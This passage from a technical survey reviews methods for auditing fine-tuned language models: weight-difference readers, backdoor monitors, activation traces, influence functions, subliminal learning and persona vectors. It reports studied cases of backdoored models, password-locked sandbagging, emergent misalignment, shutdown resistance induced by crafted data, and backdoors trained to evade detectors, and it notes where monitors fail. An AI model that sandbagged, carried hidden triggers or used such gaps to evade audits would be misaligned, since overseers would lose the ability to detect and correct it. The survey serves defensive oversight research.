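and the matrix in the middle is only $r$ by $r$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. Decomposing this small matrix into singular terms and multiplying by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ gives the terms of the full change. Every factoring of the same change leads to the same terms, apart from ties and a choice of signs that a fixed convention settles. A transformer then takes the terms as input and predicts properties of the adapter.

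For adapters of Llama-3.2-3B, W2T predicted accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a rank correlation of 0.95. An ordinary network given the stored matrices had an error of 1.29 points and a rank correlation of 0.72. An earlier network whose layers account for the ambiguity came close to W2T, with an error of 0.43 points and a rank correlation of 0.94. As with the small image classifiers, some of this success may come from recognizing the training settings. Identifying features of an adapter's training data was harder. W2T's AUROC was 0.90 for attributes of the faces used to train image-generating adapters, but only 0.61 for emotions in the text used to train language adapters.

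### Singular directions as monitors

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight change to flag inputs containing the trigger as they arrive.

The method decomposes the change to two matrices in each layer, which write the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block back into the model's activations. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each matrix's change. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. If an input produces a similarity outside the range for any direction, the monitor raises an alarm and widens that range to include the new value.

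False alarms become rarer as more inputs are processed. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$-th one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs, though the false-alarm rates that Zhong and Raghunathan measured on backdoored models were all below 1%.

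The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger in eight of nine backdoor setups, and 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the ninth setup's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. They also tested three models that developers had trained to forget a subject. The monitor flagged 95%, 91% and 36% of the responses to questions about the forgotten material.

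The same directions can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three published chat models, collected the ones most strongly aligned with each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarize what they shared. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. On a set of suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that a direction can reflect how a model actually behaves. But the method finds only behaviors that occur in the conversations, so it can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

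### Models that describe their own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to put the change into words. They fine-tune many copies $M_i$ of a model $M$, each with a known answer $y_i$ to a question $q$ about what it learned. They then train one LoRA adapter $A$, shared by all the copies, to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

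where $\oplus$ means that the adapter is added to the weights. With $A$ attached, a new fine-tuned copy should give the right answer about itself. Because weight changes add up in any order, one can also treat $M \oplus A$ as a fixed reader that takes a weight change as its input.

In the main test, each copy had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, which it mentioned only after a trigger code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies, tested it on 100 others, and asked each "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the trigger. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. They averaged 4.76, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions. Unfamiliar kinds of trigger hardly lowered the score. Although they trained the adapter only on rank-1 changes, it also worked on higher-rank changes and, less reliably, on copies in which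 training had changed every weight.

These scores are high, but the task is narrow, since it is clear from the question that there is a topic to name, and every copy differs from the original in the same way. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train on a wider range of behaviors. Their training models include 28 sandbaggers, which answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. After the first round of training, they use pairs of descriptions, one correct and one of an unrelated behavior, to teach the adapter to prefer the correct one. They report that the adapter works on models fine-tuned in very different ways and achieves the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark.

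However, a reader that always produces a plausible sentence can mislead an overseer. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) reports that both earlier methods readily invent descriptions for weight changes that contain no information. Its method trains all the weights of a separate copy of Qwen3-14B, called the Reader, and temporarily adds each frozen change to it. The prompt asks what has changed without hinting at the subject. A quarter of the training examples are controls with either no change or random noise, and the correct response to these is that there is nothing to report.

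The results were much weaker under these conditions. For changes the Reader had not trained on, at least one of 100 attempted descriptions was correct for 16% of behaviors and 2% of facts, and an auditor would still have to work out which attempt was correct. The changes do contain some usable information, since the true description was about 13% more probable per token with the matching change added than with another change of the same type. Chen, Lin and Shao checked that the fine-tuning had worked, so failed training doesn't explain the low scores. Their test differs from Goel and colleagues' in too many ways for a direct comparison, but hinting at the kind of answer probably makes the task much easier.

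### Traces in activations on unrelated text

Another way to compare two models is to run the same text through both and subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They average the difference in a middle layer separately for each of the first five tokens. They then use one technique to list the words that the averaged difference most resembles. In a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the difference to the model's activations while it writes also makes its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

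The team gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and six showed emergent misalignment. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases with five further prompts to each model. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases with 50 prompts.

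The grading was lenient in a way that matters for safety, because the agent could pass on a misaligned model by either naming the subject of the advice, such as medicine, or noticing that the advice was bad. To get a high grade, it had to identify both, as well as the general misalignment. Across all 33 models, only 30% of cases received at least 4 out of 5.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting toward baking on every input, even unrelated text. When the researchers removed this constant shift, all three models they examined got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on narrow experimental fine-tuning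 and worst on the varied training that developers give their main models.

### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) attempt the harder task of reading a network's weights with no starting model to subtract. The networks are one-layer transformers that sort four-token sequences into ten classes, each with about 2,000 weights, not counting the word vectors. They use Qwen 2.5 3B, an ordinary language model, to read the weights. A small trained layer converts every row of every weight matrix into an input token for Qwen, labeled with the matrix it came from, and a question in English follows these tokens.

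The team first tested whether the language model could use such input by training it to calculate a target network's output. It could not do the whole calculation in one pass. On one part of the network, its accuracy stopped at 45%, almost exactly what it could reach by ignoring the weights and using a shortcut in the input. The team then had the model do only the multiplications, in five passes, and used ordinary code for the other steps. Accuracy on new target networks reached 99%.

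For the auditing task, they trained a reader on about 4,400 networks of ten kinds, none of them backdoored. Some were normal, some were untrained, and others had harmless anomalies such as dead neurons, added noise or unusually strong attention weights. The reader learned to answer 17 questions, including whether a network had dead neurons and whether one pathway dominated its attention layer. To test it, they asked it 13 such questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into one suspicion score per network.

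When the trigger was the first token of the sequence, the AUROC was 0.93. At a threshold that caught 94% of backdoored networks, the reader also flagged 20% of clean ones. A broader test mixed four kinds of backdoor and gave an AUROC of 0.81. The table compares the reader with two fixed formulas, one for the total size of the weights and one for the strength of the pathway through the attention layer:

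| Kind of backdoor | Total size | Attention pathway | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Faint | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trained to evade fixed formulas | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The pathway formula did slightly better than the reader on the kind of backdoor that suits it but no better than chance on two others, while the reader did fairly well on all four. That consistency helps an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect. But if the mixed test also had 50 backdoored networks, each kind had only about a dozen, so small differences in the table mean little. In its discussion of triggers at the start, the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.752 for the best pathway formula, which is hard to reconcile with 0.927.

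Training the reader without backdoors is the most promising part of the design, because real auditors have few examples of the attacks they fear. However, the training set included anomalous networks in which a certain token led to a certain class wherever it appeared, which Kabra and colleagues call the closest harmless equivalent of a backdoor. They also acknowledge that the reader detects statistical side effects of backdoors, not the mechanism itself. One backdoor had barely changed the weights, and that network got a suspicion score of −56.5, about the same as a typical clean network.

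Learning to simulate networks first did not help overall. A reader that started from the simulator's input layers reached 0.974 on triggers at the start but fell to about chance on faint backdoors, and its AUROC on the mixture was 0.73. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector without language ability would do as well. They consider scaling the main open problem because the number of input tokens grows with the size of the target.

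### General language models as readers

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify a small network's task from a plain list of its weights, without special training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra identified the right video game for all 12 lists of weights they showed it, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights.

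Most of the information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of that layer. When the team trained networks on new games, Astra recovered the positions of objects but usually missed the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it found the nine holes but not the action that hits a mole.

The team then asked Astra to pick out the tampered member of a pair, using only text files of weights and no code. In the first two tests, the tampered model was a language model with 190 million weights that wrote gibberish after a trigger. Astra picked it in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training. When the tampered model was instead the clean model fine-tuned on poisoned examples, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the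 time. Astra identified an adapter that made a model lie or run scams in 23 of 32 cases, but performed at chance with backdoored adapters. It never found a trigger or described the harmful behavior.

The smaller difference was harder to detect here. This may not count against reading differences, because Astra had no tool for subtracting one file from the other and so couldn't use their shared starting point.

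In Bulut's method, a script first subtracts the original weights of Gemma 3 270M from those of a fine-tuned copy and writes one page listing the tokens that the difference affects most. Astra then receives the page, a few example tasks and a statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". One row of such a page showed that where the model was about to write "test", the weight change favored "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tuning runs had this effect.

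Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the revealing rows, it flagged none of the 47, and when the statement of purpose allowed the new address, it flagged only one. The page can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it.

Much of the success is due to the script. A short set of fixed rules applied to the same page had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on suspicious and innocent cases) of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for Astra, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bulut had also designed the page around this backdoor. Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an address not used in the design, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. Across two harmful changes that another language model had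 proposed, it flagged 2 of 16 models.

Bulut also tried running the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens that had become more likely. The prompts contained no trigger. Astra did better with this list than with the page:

| Models under review | Flagged from the weight change | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
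| Clean, all layers trained | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even without the trigger, and twelve passes through the models were enough to expose it. The weight page failed on adapters because half of it describes the last feed-forward block, which these adapters left unchanged. This evidence gives an overseer who can run a model little reason to rely on its weights alone.

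Bulut also describes an earlier experiment by others in which a leading language model could not tell a flattering fine-tuned model from an honest one by their weights. Flattery more closely resembles the kinds of misbehavior developers most want to foresee than a swapped web address does.

### Using a short run to forecast a full one

All these methods describe a change that training has already made. They could support a forecast only if a short trial run changed the model in the same way as the full run, but by a smaller amount.

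Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) come closest to a test in *Delta Activations*. They ran five generic prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the final activations and averaged the differences. They did this for 15 fine-tuned versions of each of three base models, covering law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and coding. Each version had trained on 3,000 examples for three passes. They then fine-tuned each base model on 20 new examples from one subject and checked which full run had the most similar activation change. In 13 of 15 cases, that run had trained on the same subject, while guessing would be right about three times.

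Longer trial runs gave similar results. A mix of versions trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples grouped by subject about as clearly as versions all trained on the same number. Varying the learning rate made the groups much less distinct, so a trial run should probably use the same rate as the full run. The raw adapter weights did not group by subject at all, perhaps because of the factoring ambiguity that W2T removes.

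Xu and colleagues also trained models on pairs of subjects. The activation change from training on mathematics and coding together had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the sum of the changes from training on each separately. Its similarity to the mathematics change alone was already 0.70, so the result is weak evidence that a forecaster could estimate the effect of a mixed dataset from small runs on its parts.

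Knowing the subject of a run does little to forecast its effects, because anyone planning the run already has the data. An overseer wants to know about side effects, and nobody seems to have tested whether a reader applied to a short run can predict the misbehavior of the full one. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run described earlier, where alignment fell late, a reader that accurately described the model at step 8 would have reported the new coding skill and no misalignment. The weights may already have contained some sign of the later drop, and researchers could look for such signs by applying a reader to checkpoints from before a drop. Any sign might be faint, since Minder and colleagues found that smaller fine-tuning sets leave weaker traces, and a reader that tends to produce false descriptions would be least reliable when the signs are faint.

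## Predicting fine-tuning effects from the starting model's gradients and activations

Instead of doing even a short trial run, a forecaster can pass the proposed data through the starting model and record its gradients and activations. Gradients show how each example would push the weights, and activations show what the model represents while processing the example. These measurements leave the model unchanged and usually take much less compute than training. But they can reveal an effect only if some sign of it exists before training begins.

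### The first-order rule

Let $f(x')$ be any quantity an overseer wants to follow, such as the log-probability that the model refuses a harmful request $x'$. One step of gradient descent on a training example $x$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(x)$. For a small enough step, the change in $f$ is approximately the dot product of its own gradient with the change in the weights:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla L(x)$$

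In a model with two weights, suppose $f(x')$ has the gradient (3, −1), the loss on $x$ has the gradient (1, 2), and $\eta$ is 0.1. The dot product is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, so the step changes $f$ by −0.1. A different training example with the gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of −5 and would raise $f$ by 0.5. The change depends on whether the same weights affect both the loss on $x$ and $f(x')$, and in which direction, so the two texts need not have anything in common.

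The rule leaves out curvature. In the first example, the step lowers the second weight by 0.2. If $f$ has a second derivative of 50 along that weight, curvature adds ½ × 50 × 0.2² = 1, and $f$ rises by 0.9 instead of falling by the predicted 0.1. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, the rule predicts a change of −0.001 and curvature adds only 0.0001, so the rule is nearly right.

### From one step to a whole run

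Applying the rule exactly over a whole run would require new gradients after every step, which amounts to doing the training. The kernel view of fine-tuning assumes instead that the gradients of the model's outputs stay as they were at the start. The only quantity needed for each pair of inputs is then a fixed similarity score, the kernel:

$$K(x', x) = \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

Here $f$ is an output of the model. If training with squared error continues until the model fits all its examples $X$ with targets $y$, the final output on a new input is

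$$f_T(x') \approx f_0(x') + K(x', X)\, K(X, X)^{-1} \,(y - f_0(X))$$

Suppose the only training example has an output gradient of (1, 2), and its output has to rise by 2. The kernel of the example with itself is 5. A new input with gradient (3, −1) has a kernel of 1 with the training example, so its output rises by 1/5 × 2 = 0.4.

Arthur Jacot and others showed in 2018 that extremely wide networks can train while the gradients of their outputs with respect to their weights stay nearly constant. A kernel computed from the starting model's gradients then predicts how training changes the outputs. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and others tested this approximation on language models fine-tuned with few examples. Across 14 tasks, the kernel often described the training well when the prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, which the model had already practiced in pretraining. The approximation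 is plausible when the weights move little and the run mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features. It fails when a run builds new features or lasts long enough to change the gradients substantially.

Safety may be especially prone to this failure. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data, such as math tutoring, can at first move the weights only in directions unrelated to safety and still damage safety later, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward weights that matter for safety. The paper derives that the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. A simple way to get this result is to suppose that movement in the safety-relevant directions starts from rest and accelerates steadily, so that it grows as $t^2$. If the starting model is at a minimum of some safety loss, the damage grows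 with the square of that movement, or $t^4$. Doubling the length of the run then multiplies the damage by 16.

In this case, the first-order rule would predict no damage from any data, because the gradient of the safety loss is zero at its minimum. A fourth-power law can't hold indefinitely, because misalignment has an upper limit. But its slow early growth would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models master the target task before they become misaligned.

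Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) tested the rule on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf defined $f$ as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of a harmless answer of similar length, on questions unrelated to the training data. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The forecast for each question was therefore the dot product of this step with the gradient of $f$. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material, then measured $f$ again at six checkpoints up to step 375. The forecasts correlated with the actual changes in $f$ at 0.77 to 0.80.

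This success says little about which data are dangerous. Across questions, the forecasts for the two datasets correlated at 0.99, so the rule mostly identified questions on which $f$ moves easily under any training. Nadaf also compared several kinds of data by the cosine similarity between the first step and the gradient of $f$. A higher value means a stronger push toward misaligned answers:

| First step trained on | Cosine similarity |
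|---|---|
| Insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| A random direction, for comparison | 0.0000029 |

An overseer using this measure would have ranked ordinary chat as more dangerous than insecure code. The rule gave insecure code a slightly higher forecast than the teaching version, by about 7% of what the two had in common. But the models' written answers showed, if anything, the reverse order, with 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

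Predicting the size of the effect is also difficult. The slope relating forecasts to real changes was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375, but it would have grown almost nineteenfold between them if every step had repeated the first at the same learning rate.

The rule has worked better as a way of producing data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that change behavior in ways a reader wouldn't expect. One of their methods uses the first-order rule in reverse. It trains a language model to rewrite the answers in an existing dataset, and rewards each rewritten example by how much one fine-tuning step on it would favor answers showing the target behavior over neutral ones. Datasets of about 150 of these examples produced the intended behaviors in Qwen3-1.7B, including resistance to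 shutdown. However, the rule should be most accurate for small datasets and short runs like these. The search could also choose examples for which the rule worked, whereas an overseer has to judge whatever dataset a developer proposes.

### Influence functions and real retraining

Influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if a training example counted slightly more or less. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the usual score of a training document $d$ for a test question $q$ as

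$$\tau(d, q) = \nabla L(q)^T H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this is the dot product from the first-order rule. The inverse accounts for the rest of the training data. If the loss curves steeply along some direction, the other examples soon stop the weights from moving further that way, while in a flat direction the weights can move a long way.

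If the gradients are again (3, −1) and (1, 2), and the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the score is 3 × 1/2 + (−1) × 2/0.5 = −2.5, whereas the plain dot product was +1. Accounting for curvature reverses the predicted effect because the second weight, with its lower curvature, can move much further.

The formula assumes that training has ended at a minimum and that $H^{-1}$ can be computed. For a model with 4 billion weights, $H$ would have 16 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC and TRAK are two of the best-known methods, while Grad-Dot leaves $H$ out.

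Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each answer. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK identified the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and the share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced the share TRAK found to almost zero. BM25, an old search method that compares the words in two texts, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

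The team found two causes. The few tokens that state a fact contribute little to an average over the whole document. The gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, also shrinks as the model becomes confident:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\, \nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A token the model predicts with 99% probability therefore counts only a hundredth as much as it would with the log-odds loss on the right. Using that loss and scoring only the ten strongest tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

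To test the scores against real retraining, they removed the highest-ranked documents from another dataset, trained the model again, and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means that a method had found more of the documents that mattered. At the largest number of removals, the results were:

| Method | Fall in accuracy, original scores | Fall in accuracy, corrected scores |
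|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature, did best both times. The corrected scores clearly contain causal information, but this experiment tested only the ranking, not whether the scores would have predicted how far accuracy would fall.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing part of a data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one may not hold for another. It cites an attempt to reduce toxic output from Pythia-160M, a small language model, by using EK-FAC to find the responsible documents. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A revised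 method that penalized selected tokens, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

Forecasting the effect of training data is harder than tracing a past effect, because influence computed at the starting model misses how the data's usefulness changes during training. Matlin and colleagues note that data that helped a model learn something may add little once the model has learned it, while other data may become useful only after the model has the prerequisites.

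### Traits passed on through unrelated data

If two texts affect the same weights, training on one can change behavior on the other, even when a reader sees no connection between them. Alex Cloud and others reported an extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with a preference for some animal wrote lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out any references to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference if it had started from the same model as the teacher, but not if it had started from an independently trained one.

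The first-order rule helps explain this. Let the common starting weights be $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On some unrelated input, let $J$ be the gradient of the starting model's output. The teacher's output there is higher than the student's by about $J \cdot \delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its step is $\eta\,(J \cdot \delta)\,J$, and the dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

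$$\eta\,(J \cdot \delta)^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If $\delta$ was a gradient step on some loss, the same calculation shows that the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

For instance, with $\delta$ = (0.2, 0.1), $J$ = (−1, 3) and $\eta$ = 0.1, the teacher's output is 0.1 higher. The student moves by (−0.01, 0.03), and the dot product with $\delta$ is +0.001. A student with different weights might have the gradient (1, −3) on this input. Raising its output in the same way would move it by (0.01, −0.03), giving a dot product of −0.001. The guarantee therefore depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights, and it covers only small steps.

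A shared start turns out to help without being necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had separately varied the random initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For the Pythia models, many runs with different settings gave these results:

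| What teacher and student shared before fine-tuning | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, but in one run the probability rose by 61.1 points. In another model family, OLMo, transfer occurred in 48% of students that shared only the pretraining data and 37% of those that shared only the initial weights. The gradient argument therefore doesn't fully explain transfer.

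Some of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher used each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A forecaster could measure these frequencies without gradients, but could not identify the animal from them alone.

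Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that transfer is strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappears when training changes all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-weight model, so it doesn't always require LoRA. Predicting exactly which trait a student will acquire may also be hard, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that signals for one trait spill over to related ones.

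### Persona vectors

Activation methods look for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, then check whether the training data point that way. Runjin Chen and others introduced the best-known version, persona vectors, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

1. Write one prompt that brings out a trait, such as "evil", and another that suppresses it.
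2. Have the model answer a set of questions under each prompt, and use a judge model to keep only coherent answers that fit the prompt.
3. Average the activations in one layer over each group of answers.
4. Subtract one average from the other to get the vector $v$.

Adding $v$ to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait. To forecast the effect of a dataset, Chen and others compare its answers $y_i$ with the starting model's own answers $\hat{y}_i$ to the same prompts:

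$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\right) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $a$ is the average activation over an answer. This is the projection difference. Suppose the training answers lie 4 units along the "evil" direction on average. If the model's own answers lie at 3.9, perhaps because the prompts are about crime, there is little new to learn. If they lie at 1, training will probably push the model toward the trait.

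Chen and others tested datasets designed to bring out evil, sycophancy or hallucination to different degrees. The shift along a persona vector, measured after training, had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the strength of the trait. The projection difference, which needs no training, also predicted trait strength well. Computing it requires the starting model to answer the dataset's prompts, which takes time for a large dataset.

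The method assumes that someone has named the right trait in advance and that training will move the model along that trait's existing direction. Averaging also hides rare examples. If 1% of the answers lie 10 units further along the direction than the model's own answers and the rest match, the projection difference is only 0.1. Scoring examples individually could reveal these outliers, and *DataShield* (2026) aims to do this when filtering apparently harmless data. Its hypothesis is that such data weaken safety mainly by making the model more compliant, so it uses a direction for compliance as well as one for perceiving harm.

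There is good evidence that some of these directions exist long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 public pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3-7B. The method already worked after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still strengthened the corresponding traits in the finished chat model. They found similar results for a second model, Apertus-8B.

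But the directions were not complete at that point. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. The "evil" vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while a vector for humor had barely emerged by the end. A forecaster should therefore extract the vector from the actual starting model. Even if adding the vector changes the model's behavior, that doesn't by itself show that training on a given dataset will move the model in that direction.

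### Injecting a dataset's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to avoid choosing a trait direction in advance. They run every training example through the starting model and average the activations at the final token, separately for each layer. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations while the unchanged model answers test questions:

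$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the dataset's average in layer $l$. The resulting answers are the forecast. On one GPU, this took 10% to 27% of the time needed to train a LoRA adapter.

The main test used data that seemed harmless but carried a hidden preference, as in subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the preferences. For Qwen3-14B, the shares of answers naming each favorite were:

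| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the increase. Raising $\alpha$ didn't help, because the model began to write nonsense at $\alpha = 3$. Adding one constant vector apparently can't reproduce the accumulated effect of training on 8,747 examples.

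The New York forecast got even the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on comparison data without the hidden preference also reduced the share, to 0.8%, so the cause was probably something the two runs had in common, which the injected average didn't capture.

Wang and colleagues also predicted the share of unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. The share was 40.75% before training and rose in all four cases, as predicted. But the forecasts missed by 4.0 percentage points on average, hardly better than the 4.2 points from predicting no change. For one dataset, subtracting the average activation raised the share of unsafe answers slightly more than adding it did, which suggests that the rise did not depend on the direction of the average activation.

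A further weakness is that Wang and colleagues tried strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". A forecaster would have to fix the strength beforehand or learn it from earlier runs.

Zhang and colleagues' June 2026 study of emergent misalignment is the source of the earlier finding that activations before training account for 20–50% of the variation in later scores. They projected the starting model's activations on each test question onto 150 random directions, squared the results, and used them to fit a linear model that predicts the fine-tuned model's score on each question. Fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so the method can predict scores on new questions more readily than the results of a new training run.

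The team also found that when activations on a test question and on the training prompts overlapped more before fine-tuning, they tended to shift in the same way. An overseer could measure this overlap in advance to estimate where a change might spread, but not whether the change would be harmful.

### Features in the training data

A probe is a small classifier that detects a chosen property from activations, so someone has to choose the property. A sparse autoencoder finds many candidate properties without labels. It rewrites an activation vector $z$ as a much longer list $h$ in which nearly all entries are zero, then reconstructs $z$ from the list:

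$$h = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e z - b), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d h + b$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries. Each remaining entry, or feature, often responds to one recognizable concept, such as a mathematical definition.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used such features to predict which subjects a fine-tuning run would affect. They put worked examples from the training data into the prompt and recorded which features changed most. The prompt stands in for training because examples can have similar effects in either place. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a set of 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 features that changed most with the prompt were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning.

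They then measured how strongly those 100 features responded to other subjects. Across subjects, the resulting score had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance for each of three models. One version of the score adds up squared changes, so it is never negative and can indicate how much performance on a subject will change but not whether it will improve or decline.

Preference data offer a more direct comparison because each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard result for training that maximizes a reward $r$ while staying close to the starting model $\pi_0$:

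$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting behavior. Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain flattery before training, and $r/\beta$ is 2 higher for those answers than for the others. Training multiplies their odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises their share to 6.9%. Under this formula, training reweights the answers the model can already give, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

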